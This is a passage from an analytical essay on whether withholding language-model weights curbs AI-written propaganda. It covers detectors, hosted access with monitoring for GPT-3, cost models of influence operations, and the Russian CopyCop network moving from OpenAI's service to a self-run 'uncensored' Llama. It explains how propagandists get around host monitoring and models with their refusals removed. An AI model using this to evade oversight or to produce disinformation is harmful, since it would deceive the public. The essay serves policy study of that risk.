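The need for research access is the only argument for release that concerns the benefit to defenders, and it doesn't require giving the weights to everybody. The 30 groups already had what they needed to build detectors. Wider release might bring in a talented outsider whom no vetting process would have picked, but it can also undermine another developer's decision to withhold a model. The Brown students who replicated GPT-2 did so by adapting Grover's code.

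### OpenAI's rival detector

OpenAI's research weakened the claim that defenders need the generator. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, built a detector from RoBERTa, a model designed to analyse text rather than write it. It identified text from the full GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, and RoBERTa detectors consistently beat those built from GPT-2 models of equivalent size. OpenAI described the finding as partly contrary to the Grover finding.

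A defender needs samples of the generator's writing to train such a detector, but does not need the generator's weights. A laboratory can therefore give defenders much of what they need without releasing the weights, as OpenAI did when it published samples from all four sizes of GPT-2 in May 2019. This seems the strongest objection to the Grover team's argument, although it holds only if the samples resemble what attackers will produce.

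Even a change in sampling method could make a detector fail. One RoBERTa detector was trained on text in which GPT-2 chose each word from the 40 most likely. It scored about 99% on similar text, but only 50%, no better than chance, when GPT-2 drew from its whole vocabulary. An attacker can change this setting in seconds. OpenAI largely solved the problem by training a detector on nucleus samples. That detector scored between 94% and 97% on the full model's text under all three sampling methods.

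Further training was harder to counter. When Solaiman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of an earlier, simpler detector dropped to 76%. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing and found that Grover then failed to flag most of its output. Short texts were also difficult to detect. The RoBERTa detector needed about 70 words to pass 90% accuracy, and most social media posts are shorter than that.

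### A million posts

A detector with 95% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags, because machine-written posts may be rare. If a platform checks a million posts, of which 1% are machine-written, and the detector is right about 95% of each kind, it will flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human-written ones.

| | Machine-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 990,000 |
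| Flagged as machine-written | 9,500 | 49,500 |
| Passed as human | 500 | 940,500 |

The platform flags 59,000 posts, and people wrote 84% of them. In general, the share of flags that are correct is *bt*/(*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the share of posts that are machine-written, *t* is the share of those the detector catches, and *f* is the share of human posts it wrongly flags. When machine-written posts are rare, *f* matters far more than *t*.

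In August 2019, OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. At 99.9%, a detector on the same platform would catch 9,990 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 990 human-written ones. At 99.99%, it would wrongly flag 99.

Correctly flagging a text as machine-written does not prove that it is deceptive. Someone writing in a second language may use a model to express an honest opinion more clearly, while a propagandist may write every word by hand.

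### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe provide a more general way to judge premise 5. Publication helps attackers more when they would not otherwise have obtained the knowledge and are able to apply it. The same is true for defenders, but their benefit also depends on whether publication brings more people to work on a remedy, whether an effective remedy exists, and how hard that remedy is to spread. Software flaws and text generators differ on most of these factors.

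| Factor | Software flaw | Text generator such as Grover |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because they look for flaws themselves | States could build one, while smaller groups might have to wait for a copy |
| Can attackers use it? | They may need to write a working attack first | They only need to run the weights |
| Does publication attract defenders? | Yes, above all the software's maker | Yes, mainly researchers and platforms |
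| Is there an effective remedy? | Usually a patch that removes the flaw | Only partial ones, such as detectors |
| Can the remedy spread easily? | Often through an automatic update | Each platform must adopt it, and readers must change their habits |

The remedy matters most, since no patch can make people less willing to believe text that sounds like journalism. A detector leaves that weakness in place, and when OpenAI published its RoBERTa detector, it conceded that the release would help adversaries evade detection. Even so, Shevlane and Dafoe do not conclude that publishing AI research always favours attackers.

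### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Detectors have become much better at identifying long machine-written texts that nobody has tried to disguise. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared Pangram, a commercial detector, with general-purpose models given only a written instruction. One member of the team works for Pangram's maker. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully machine-written documents. Pangram wrongly flagged none of 9,687 English documents written by people, and Gemini wrongly flagged one. If those rates held for the million posts, Gemini would catch 9,700 machine-written ones and wrongly flag about 100 written by people.

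These results also weaken the Grover team's case for open weights. Desai and colleagues found little sign that models are especially good at recognising their own writing. In a smaller sample, the best closed models were about 94% accurate at judging who had written the prose, compared with 83% for the best open-weight model. A defender can now get that higher accuracy through a hosted service, without downloading a model.

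Not every tool is this good. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, proposed that an institution decide how many false accusations it will tolerate before choosing a detector. Pangram was the only tool they tested that could keep false alarms to 0.5% without losing accuracy, and even that rate would mean 4,950 false accusations in the million posts. The false-alarm rate also depends on the threshold for calling a text machine-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) examined essays from before ChatGPT existed and found that the false-alarm rate of GPTZero, another commercial detector, rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" and less confident verdicts as machine writing.

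Simple attempts to disguise AI-written text still evade detection fairly often. Epoch AI, a research group, gave models five passages by a real author and asked them to write a new piece in the same style. The June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors missed between 10% and 18% of these imitations, and about a quarter or more of those in scientific writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that a commercial rewriting tool was more effective, lowering the average score from the detector Pangram to close to zero.

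Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) ran the test most relevant to propaganda. In *When Detection Fails*, they generated 505,159 short posts on 11 divisive topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. They used two OpenAI models and two of Meta's open Llama models, both as supplied and after further training on at most 2,000 tweets. This training cost between 3 cents and $26 per model and took no more than three hours.

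In tests where people had written half the posts, GPTZero's accuracy on posts from OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 94.5% before the further training to 49.4% after it, which is no better than guessing. People did little better, at 54%. A RoBERTa detector trained on the retrained model's output reached 72%, but a real defender would rarely have thousands of posts known to come from the attacker's private model.

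Dawkins and colleagues also tested whether having the public version of the attacker's model helps a defender. Detectors trained on the original Llama models' output scored only 50% to 56% on posts from the retrained versions. Open weights helped the attacker, who could retrain the model in private, much more than they helped the defender. For short posts, this is good evidence for premise 5, although the study did not include Pangram or the 2026 models, which might do better.

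The study is weaker evidence for withholding weights, because GPT-4o was never available to download. The team retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, and it became the hardest of the four models to detect. OpenAI hosted the model and so had a chance to notice a customer doing this, but 2,000 ordinary tweets would hardly look suspicious.

Defenders have a better chance when they examine whole networks instead of single posts. The Middlebury researchers pointed out that Grover almost never flagged human writing as machine-written, so even a few flags within one network would be informative. Suppose a detector flags only 2% of machine-written posts and 0.01% of human posts. In a network of 5,000 posts, it would flag about 100 if a machine wrote them all, and probably none or one if people did. Platforms can also check when accounts post, which internet addresses they share and whom they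 follow, none of which requires having the model that wrote the text.

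## GPT-3: access through a monitored service instead of a download

OpenAI's next language model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and began offering access to it on 11 June, but did not release the weights. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers, which returned GPT-3's continuation. OpenAI hoped that hosted access would let others use the model while OpenAI kept control of it.

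In its launch post, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering GPT-3 as a service instead of a download. Sales would pay for research, smaller companies could use a model they could not afford to run, and OpenAI could respond to misuse. It admitted that it could not predict how people would use GPT-3, and thought it safer to start with narrow access and widen it than to release a model it could not take back.

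According to Shevlane's interviews, the GPT-3 service began in early 2020 as an internal tool that let more of OpenAI's staff experiment with the model, and some of them later realised that it might sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and one interviewee said that showing OpenAI could make money was good for that relationship. Caution and commercial interest both favoured offering a service instead of a download, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the decision.

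### What a host can do

Shevlane (2022) calls this approach "structured access". The developer lets people use a model as a tool without giving them the information needed to copy or alter it. Laboratories that print DNA to order do something similar when they screen each order for dangerous sequences.

Structured access needs rules about who may use the model and for what, and a way to stop users from getting around them by retraining or copying the model. GPT-2's staged release had neither, since anyone who downloaded a small version could do anything with it. The small versions were also worse at everything, including harmless tasks. Leaving out part of a published model works no better. Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the code that makes it produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users who found replacement code online had the complete chatbot,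 and everyone else had one that did not work.

OpenAI could be more selective with GPT-3. Before a customer launched an application, OpenAI's staff asked who would use it and how freely those users could generate text. Staff could reject a tool for running social media accounts and approve one that answered questions about mathematics. Usage quotas limited mass production of text and made it harder to train an imitation on GPT-3's output. By March 2021, GPT-3 was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day, more than anyone could read. OpenAI therefore built software to screen the text, including a classifier for political content.

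OpenAI could also change the rules after launch. In April 2021, it found through monitoring that players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI had the game's makers add a filter, though players complained that it also blocked phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". If OpenAI had published the weights, it would probably not have noticed the problem and could not have required a fix. OpenAI (2024) later made the same point about state-linked hackers it had cut off from newer models, who could have run downloaded weights on their own machines.

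Monitoring works less well when the text looks innocent. In the summer of 2020, a Berkeley undergraduate, Liam Porr, used GPT-3 to write roughly one self-help blog post a day for two weeks. He had no account, so a doctoral student ran his prompts. Porr supplied a title, a summary and the opening sentences, then chose from five to ten outputs and edited very little. One post reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. Porr stopped by choice, not because OpenAI noticed. He told Shevlane that nothing in the posts showed that they broke a rule. They were deceptive because of where he posted them and because he didn't say that a machine had written them.

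OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that in almost two years of running the service, the company had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3. The misuse was much more varied than the disinformation OpenAI had prepared for, and included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had capped the length of outputs because it feared long misleading articles, but a trial showed that the caps had little effect on violations. It came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk. The small number of propaganda cases is only mildly reassuring, because a medical scam is easier to recognise from its text than a political opinion posted under a false name.

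Hosted access also gives the developer a lot of power, which bears on premise 6, that the harm avoided outweighs the benefits of openness lost. A company that sells a model decides who may use it and has a financial interest in that decision. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules instead. He adds that open weights let each person use a model but give them no say over how others use it, and that new tools often help those who already have power. For example, an employer can install surveillance software on an employee's computer, but the employee can't do the same to the employer. This is a good argument against equating open weights with democracy, but it doesn't remove the concern about developer power in GPT-3's case, because OpenAI set the rules itself.

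### How long the model stayed out of reach

Hosted access can restrain propagandists only while they have no comparable model to download. They had no downloadable equivalent of GPT-2 for four to seven months, and none of GPT-3 for about two years. One of Shevlane's interviewees at OpenAI had expected GPT-3's lead to last "a year, at best".

The main reason was the cost of computing. The Brown students had valued the training run for their copy of GPT-2 at about $50,000. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 set of case studies, estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a plausible range of $5 million to $33 million. Connor Leahy, who had decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2, now wanted an open GPT-3 so that researchers without much money could study its inner workings. He helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer research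 group. Google could not spare the group enough processors, and a global chip shortage delayed the ones a cloud computing company had offered to buy. By February 2022 EleutherAI's largest model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

In May 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, the first open model equal in quality to GPT-3, although researchers needed approval to download it. BLOOM, a similar model from an international research project, followed soon afterwards, and anyone could download it.

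Meanwhile, companies that could have published a rival model often had reasons not to. Cohere in Canada and AI21 in Israel trained similar models and sold access under rules much like OpenAI's. Shevlane noticed that AI21's terms of use often linked the company's own name to OpenAI's charter, apparently by mistake. Premise 4, that others will not soon reproduce a withheld model, held better for GPT-3 than for GPT-2 because a copy cost far more and companies could now earn money by keeping the weights private.

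### The lesson in the paper

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights but published its most important lesson, that a much larger language model, trained on much more text with much more computing power, gains new abilities without any radically new method. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argued in 2021 that more than 99% of the damage was done when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. On this view, the paper showed every rich organisation what to build, and restricting the service afterwards was close to security theatre.

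OpenAI's staff had worried about this too. One told Shevlane that they delayed the paper by some months and deliberately made it long and dull, with many graphs and few striking samples. The commercial launch undid much of this effort, because early users posted their results online and made GPT-3 famous. Restricting access to the model gave OpenAI no control over how others used the idea behind it.

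There is good evidence that the idea behind GPT-3 helped others build similar models. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the biggest accelerator of such models. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power, and mainly lacked the insight that such a model would be worth building. Rethink Priorities estimates that without the relevant papers, another group would have taken about six months longer, with a range of one to eighteen months, to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the underlying regularities.

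For mass-produced persuasion, however, the 99% figure seems far too high. A small propaganda firm needed weights or an account, and could do very little with the news that a $12 million training run would work. EleutherAI's figure depends on the top 1% of dangerous actors, whom it expects to be able to build their own models, doing more than 99% of the harm. That may be right for some dangers, but text is also useful to many smaller operators. EleutherAI also argued that if unpaid volunteers could build such a model, almost anyone could, but its own difficulties over the next year suggest otherwise. The paper encouraged companies to train large models, and some of them later published the weights, so it probably did help propagandists indirectly.

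### GPT-3 as a propagandist

Two groups tested GPT-3's usefulness for propaganda while the model was still fairly new. Much stronger models have since replaced it, but the results show what an attacker could have done in the early 2020s.

OpenAI gave Ben Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) free access to GPT-3. Their 2021 report, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, covers six tasks from real disinformation campaigns.

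| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Varied short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a prompt such as a headline | Good, and consistent after further training |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten from another point of view | Reasonably good, in a small test |
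| Seeding | A new conspiracy story in the manner of QAnon | Convincing style, unknown effect on believers |
| Wedging | Messages aimed at members of a religious or racial group | Credible within minutes with a human partner |
| Persuasion | Messages about leaving Afghanistan or imposing sanctions on China | Some survey respondents changed their positions |

In the persuasion test, people read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected. The share of respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled. This is a striking result for so little text, but it was partly due to the researchers' selection, and few respondents are likely to have held firm views on the sanctions beforehand.

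CSET concluded that GPT-3 could help propagandists but not replace them. Buchanan thought its real power lay in scale, since operators could try many variants of a message, according to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021). Because GPT-3's text was so hard to distinguish from human writing, CSET recommended that defenders concentrate on fake accounts and other ways of spreading messages. That advice fits the doubt about whether producing text is what limits attackers (premise 2).

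CSET had no real propaganda to compare with GPT-3's. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, using survey data from December 2021. They took six articles from covert campaigns that probably originated in Russia or Iran and identified the main claim of each. For each claim, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from the original article and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style and length, and had it write three new articles. They asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with the claims. Each person had read about only some of them.

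Of people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original human-written propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's unedited version. GPT-3's version therefore raised agreement by 19 percentage points, compared with 23 for the original.

Goldstein and colleagues found that with a little human editing, GPT-3's articles were on average at least as persuasive as the original propaganda. Two of the 18 articles did not make the intended claim, so the researchers excluded them, as a propagandist would have. They also had a fluent English speaker improve the instructions given to GPT-3.

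This is strong evidence for premise 1, that a model makes deceptive text cheaper or more persuasive, because GPT-3 could match the professionals with a fraction of the effort. It is weaker evidence of harm to public opinion. The survey gave respondents each article to read and asked for their opinions immediately, whereas a real campaign has to find readers, and its effect may fade. In an interview with Hanks for The Debrief, an online magazine, Goldstein warned against assuming that a campaign works just because it uses AI. The UK AI Security Institute has since tested how persuasive newer models are.

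### What a usable post costs

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, asks how reliable a model must be before it saves a propagandist money. He builds on Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues' general comparison between writing and reviewing, adding estimates from real propaganda offices and a cost for getting caught.

As before, *w* is the hourly wage, *c* the machine cost of a draft and *p* the share of drafts that are usable. If a person writes *L* posts an hour and reviews drafts *a* times as fast, a post costs *w/L* by hand and, with a model,

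(*c* + *w/(aL)*)/*p*.

(Musser writes α for *a* and *IC*, for inference cost, for *c*.) The model breaks even when this equals *w/L*. Multiplying both sides by *pL/w* gives

*p* = 1/*a* + *cL/w*.

The first term is the time it takes to review a draft divided by the time it takes to write a post. The second is the machine's price divided by the cost of a handwritten post.

Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour mostly from job advertisements and news reports about Russian operations. Studies of programmers who work with AI supplied the estimates of reviewing speed, which ranged from 2 to 10 times the speed of writing. At the middle of these ranges, the hourly wage *w* is $5.47, the hourly output *L* is 15 posts and the reviewing speed *a* is 6 times the writing speed. A draft costs about one cent. The break-even share of usable drafts is then 1/6 +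 (0.01 × 15)/5.47, or about 0.19, so an operator would save money even if four out of five drafts were useless.

Musser's headline figure is higher, at 0.25, because it averages the results of 10,000 random draws from the ranges instead of using their midpoints. Slow reviewers raise the break-even share by more than fast ones lower it. The average of 1/*a* for speeds between 2 and 10 is about 0.20, compared with 0.17 at the midpoint speed. In 95% of the draws, the break-even share was between 0.12 and 0.51.

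At the midpoint values, a draft costs about seven cents to generate and review, and the cost of a campaign depends heavily on how many drafts are usable.

| Method | Cost per usable post | Cost of 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | $0.36 | $3.65 million |
| Model, 10% of drafts usable | $0.71 | $7.08 million |
| Model, 25% usable | $0.28 | $2.83 million |
| Model, 50% usable | $0.14 | $1.42 million |
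| Model, 70% usable | $0.10 | $1.01 million |
| Model, 75% usable | $0.09 | $0.94 million |

Ten million posts is a realistic number for a state. Musser estimates that Twitter's partial records of covert campaigns up to December 2021 contained about 17 million posts linked to Serbia and 15 million linked to Turkey. The share of usable drafts was probably also well above the break-even point, since 16 of GPT-3's 18 articles (89%) in the propaganda experiment made the intended claim. Musser acknowledges that this is a low standard for "usable", and the experiment tested articles rather than posts.

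A saving of $2.7 million over 10 million posts would matter to a private firm that sells propaganda, but perhaps not to a government. The cost model also leaves out fake accounts and distribution, which may cost more than the writing. This is another reason to doubt premise 2.

### How monitoring raises the price, and how an open model lowers it again

Suppose the propagandist uses a hosted model and the host monitors for abuse. Each draft has a chance *q* of getting the account closed, and opening a new one costs *k* in staff time. Monitoring adds *qk* to the cost of every draft, including discarded ones, so a usable post costs (*c* + *w/(aL)* + *qk*)/*p*. Musser assumes, perhaps generously, that getting around each closure takes between half an hour and two hours of work, at an average cost of $6.84.

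If the host closes an account once every 1,000 drafts, replacing it adds less than a cent to the seven-cent cost of each draft. At one closure per 100 drafts, the cost of each draft nearly doubles, but with a model whose output is 75% usable, a usable post still costs about half as much as one written by hand. The operator would return to human writers only when *q* reached about 3%, or one closure every 34 drafts. Each account would then produce about 25 usable posts before it was lost. Writing 25 posts by hand costs a little over $9, about the same as reviewing 34 drafts and replacing the account. Musser's average for this threshold across the random draws is 4%, with a range from 0.9% to 12%.

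Detection at that rate would be hard, as Porr's blog posts suggest, but a host could at least aim for it. The calculation changes completely once the propagandist can download another model. Let *p*₁ be the usable share for the hosted model and *p*₂ the share for the open one. If drafts cost the same to generate on both, the hosted model is the cheaper choice only as long as

*qk* < (*c* + *w/(aL)*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂)/*p*₂.

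With 75% usable output from the hosted model and 70% from the open one, the limit for *q* is about 0.07%. One closure every 1,350 drafts is enough to make the operator switch, and after that better monitoring has no effect. Over 10 million posts, the switch costs the propagandist about $67,000, the difference between the last two rows of the table. Without an open model, perfect monitoring would have cost the propagandist $2.7 million by forcing a return to human writers. (Musser's summary of results gives an average of $740,000 for what appears to be the same pair of models, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.)

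This is the clearest quantitative support for premise 3, that release is irreversible and gives the ability to people who would otherwise lack it. It also means a single developer gains little from guarding its own model after somebody else has published one nearly as good. The open model only has to clear the break-even point and come fairly close to its hosted rival.

Running an open model takes some skill but not much money. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 that BLOOM could write 150 million words in a day for $240 of computing, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's service. The operator would need someone with the ability of a top computer science graduate for about three months. Musser considers a propagandist who spends $600 on further training for an open model, to match a hosted model whose monitoring catches 0.1% of drafts, and finds that the propagandist recovers the expense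 after about 130,000 posts.

Training a new model from scratch is much less economical. GPT-3's training cost $4.6 million by one estimate, and at that price a new model would pay off only after roughly 410 million posts, even if every draft were usable. States could afford this, as critics of OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 had pointed out, but they would have little reason to spend the money if they could use someone else's weights for free.

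However, propagandists do not always choose the cheapest method. In April 2023 a researcher found networks of Twitter accounts posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message. Their operators had apparently used OpenAI's monitored service and posted its output without reading it. Musser suggests that convenience may matter more to propagandists than cost. Monitoring can still catch operators who stay with a hosted service, and OpenAI later caught several campaigns this way, though other operators moved to open weights.

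## CopyCop: a propaganda network that runs on freely downloadable models

CopyCop, a Russian network of imitation news sites, switched from a hosted model to open weights while researchers were watching. It began by copying other outlets' articles, then used OpenAI's models to rewrite them, and has since very likely used altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own server. The switch makes CopyCop a good test of premise 3, that releasing a model gives the ability to people who would otherwise lack it, and that nobody can undo the release.

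### How a planted story spreads

CopyCop works closely with a larger operation that Microsoft named Storm-1516. VIGINUM, the French government unit that tracks foreign interference online, examined 77 of the operation's campaigns from August 2023 to March 2025. Thirty-five attacked Ukraine and its leaders, and the other 42 targeted Western governments and politicians or the Russian opposition, often before elections. Many relied on a fake witness. In September 2023, for example, a woman claimed on video that she worked at Cartier's New York shop and that the Ukrainian president's wife had spent more than $1 million there. Fact-checkers concluded that she was a student who had lived in St Petersburg.

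The operators launched 45 of the campaigns from throwaway accounts and at least 18 from CopyCop's sites and accounts. In at least half of the cases, they then placed the story in foreign media, mostly in Africa and the Middle East, so that it seemed to come from an independent source. Pro-Russian influencers and other Russian networks spread it from there. VIGINUM thinks the operators paid for much of this help. The administrator of one X account admitted taking $100 for a post, and the news site The South African said it had received about €620 for an article.

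VIGINUM counted more than 290 CopyCop sites, filled mostly with press articles that generative AI had reworded. The reworded articles make a site look like a working newspaper to readers who arrive through a planted story. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, lists 35 sites aimed at Americans. Only six of them had carried the network's own stories or attracted any mention on social media, and the other 29 just republished rewritten news. The company's earlier report, *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), found that the network was getting significant engagement with a small number of articles written by people.

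Recorded Future concludes that John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who lives in Moscow, very likely runs the sites. It believes he has support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow institute. Dougan has denied any connection with the Russian government. The EU sanctioned him in December 2025, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*, but the operation continued. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reported in April that US Vice President JD Vance had repeated one of its stories. In July, DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) still ranked Storm-1516 among Russia's most active operations.

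### What a language model changed at DCWeekly

One site in the network, DCWeekly, started using a language model so abruptly that researchers could compare its articles before and after. Until 20 September 2023 it copied articles word for word, largely from the hyperpartisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with its own. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere the same day, mostly by Fox News and Russian state media. One of the first rewritten articles included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

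*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 DCWeekly articles from April to November 2023 and found that the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch as in a busy earlier period. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the gain.

The range of subjects also widened. Wack and colleagues used software to estimate each article's mix of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of that mix, −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of topic *i*. Entropy is zero if an article has a single topic and rises as the topics become more evenly balanced. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This measures the mix of subjects within each article, not across the site, so the wider choice of sources is more direct evidence that the site as a whole became more varied. The site also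 published more about guns and crime, even after the researchers allowed for its coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

To measure persuasion, they picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The copied ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

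Unlike in the earlier GPT-3 experiments, DCWeekly had already been stealing finished articles, which costs almost nothing, so savings on writers alone can't explain the extra output. A more likely explanation is that the model let the site use many more sources. It could translate a Russian article or give a neutral American one the cynical tone the operators wanted, whereas before, they had needed articles that already had the right slant. Wack and colleagues also found notes in which the model had scored articles for importance, apparently to help choose what to publish. They could not rule out other changes inside the operation at the same time. Still, this is evidence for premise 1 from a working propaganda site, and it suggests a model can be useful even to someone who already has free text.

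### From OpenAI's service to a private server

By March 2024 CopyCop had published more than 19,000 articles, not counting DCWeekly's. Its sites typically uploaded one every hour. On one site, more than 90 articles still contained the operators' instruction to take a conservative stance against the French government. Recorded Future found several other signs of OpenAI's models, so the network had apparently used a hosted service for about six months while publishing evidence that it was doing so.

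In October 2024 the Washington Post, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted, described more than 150 Russian documents that a European intelligence service had obtained. According to the documents, Dougan's sites began to have difficulty reaching Western AI systems that spring, and he pressed for money to build a server that could generate its own text. The GRU paid, and the server was running by the summer. The documents, as the newspaper describes them, do not establish whether an AI company had closed his accounts. But the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* (2024) states that the server was meant to avoid foreign hosting services that would block the work. The GRU also helped pay the rent of the apartment that housed it.

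The evidence that the server runs Llama is good but indirect. At a Moscow round table in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased against Russia, mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama (one altered so that it no longer refuses requests), and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train it on. A month later, a CopyCop article included a statement that the model's knowledge ended in January 2023, close to the March 2023 cutoff of the Llama model that Recorded Future considered the best match. Models often get such details about themselves wrong, so Dougan's remarks are stronger evidence. Recorded Future also found a login page for a private chatbot on a site linked to him. The move to a self-run model is well supported, but the exact model and what the server ran in its first months are less certain.

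The private model had drawbacks. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following other instructions, and some published articles include the model's requests for clarification of the task. Recorded Future found only "marginal improvements" in the network's methods. According to *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024), the network had twelve known sites in early 2024 and had added more than 120 by June. Much of the growth in 2024 came before the new server was running. The network added at least 300 more sites in 2025, some in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

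The network's audience also appears to have grown only modestly after the server started. NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, told the Washington Post that the network's views had risen from 37.7 million in May 2024 to 64 million in October. These appear to be running totals from September 2023. If so, the network averaged about 4.7 million views a month up to May and 5.3 million afterwards, even though the later period included the last months of an American presidential campaign.

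### The instructions left in French articles

In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of what the network asks its models to do. They collected 2,646 French articles published on 84 imitation news sites in the year to 1 December 2025. They compared these with 2,385 articles by journalists on similar subjects, supplied by the group that owns the newspaper Ouest-France.

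They used an open model to search each article for text the operators had not meant to publish. It flagged 238 articles, or 9%, on 50 of the 84 sites. Of these, 115 contained the writing model's comments on its task, such as a note that the original article did not mention President Macron. Another 81, mostly on one site, contained text in which the writing model was described as some kind of expert. The other 42 contained stray English, which is weaker evidence because one example, an invitation to subscribe by email, could have come from the site's publishing software.

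One article, about Jeffrey Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell, opens with the model's report on how it handled ten instructions. According to the report, the model rewrote the source in French, removed all references to other media, condemned Macron and Ukraine's leaders, and spoke well of Vladimir Putin. The report lists an instruction about France's economic problems as not applicable because the source did not mention the economy. The article itself praises Putin's clear-sightedness, even though its subject is Maxwell. Only this article contains the full list, but comments in others suggest that the operators used similar instructions widely.

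Icard and colleagues then compared the writing with real journalism.

| Measure | Ouest-France group | CopyCop |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences with a quotation | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Objectivity score | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Subjectivity score | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Articles that share over half their sentences with another | 2.5% | About 10% |

The objectivity score is *F*/(*F* + *O*), where *F* counts mainly signs of factual detail, such as names, dates and amounts, and *O* counts signs of opinion, such as "we" and subjective adjectives. CopyCop's articles scored lower on 19 of 20 topics. They also used more vague words, and their tone grew more negative towards the end.

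Several of these differences fit the leaked instructions. A model told to leave out other media will probably quote fewer people, and one told to condemn three sets of leaders will sound opinionated. But the two collections also differ in purpose and publisher, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of using a model. Icard and colleagues cite earlier work on propaganda that VIGINUM identified in 2023, in which only 35% of articles had adequate sources, compared with 80% in the mainstream press. Thin sourcing may therefore be common in propaganda whether or not a model writes it. The researchers also did not have people check the flagged articles, and they could collect only what was still online as the sites were disappearing.

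To identify the model, the researchers relied on the fact that language models asked to rewrite a text tend to change it less if a machine wrote it than if a human did. They had each of seven open models rewrite every article using seven different prompts. They scored the similarity of each rewrite to the original as 1 − *d*/*m*, where *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other and *m* is the length of the longer text. If 200 changes separate two texts of 1,000 characters, the score is 0.8.

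All three of the Llama models that Recorded Future suspected changed CopyCop's articles less than they changed the journalists' articles. So did a model from the French company Mistral and another based on it, although nobody had suspected either. The gap was widest for the Mistral model. Google's Gemma changed CopyCop's articles more, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no significant difference. Because five of the seven models changed CopyCop's articles less, the test is compatible with Llama but cannot single it out, and Icard and colleagues accept that Mistral models may have been involved. They did not test OpenAI's models, so the result cannot rule those out either. The leaked comments are much stronger evidence that a machine wrote the articles than the rewriting test is of which model it was.

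### How open weights became common

Dougan could switch to a private model because many were available by 2024. EleutherAI's early models were weaker than GPT-3, and the open models that matched it in 2022 were too large for most people to run.

Meta changed this in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of smaller and more efficient models. It offered the weights only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Kapoor and colleagues take the leak as proof that a developer can hardly enforce limits on who downloads a model. Meta released Llama 2 openly for most commercial uses in July 2023, and Llama 3 followed in April 2024, the same spring that Dougan's access to Western services was failing. The two altered versions of Llama 3 that Recorded Future thinks CopyCop most likely used have 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of GPT-3's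 size.

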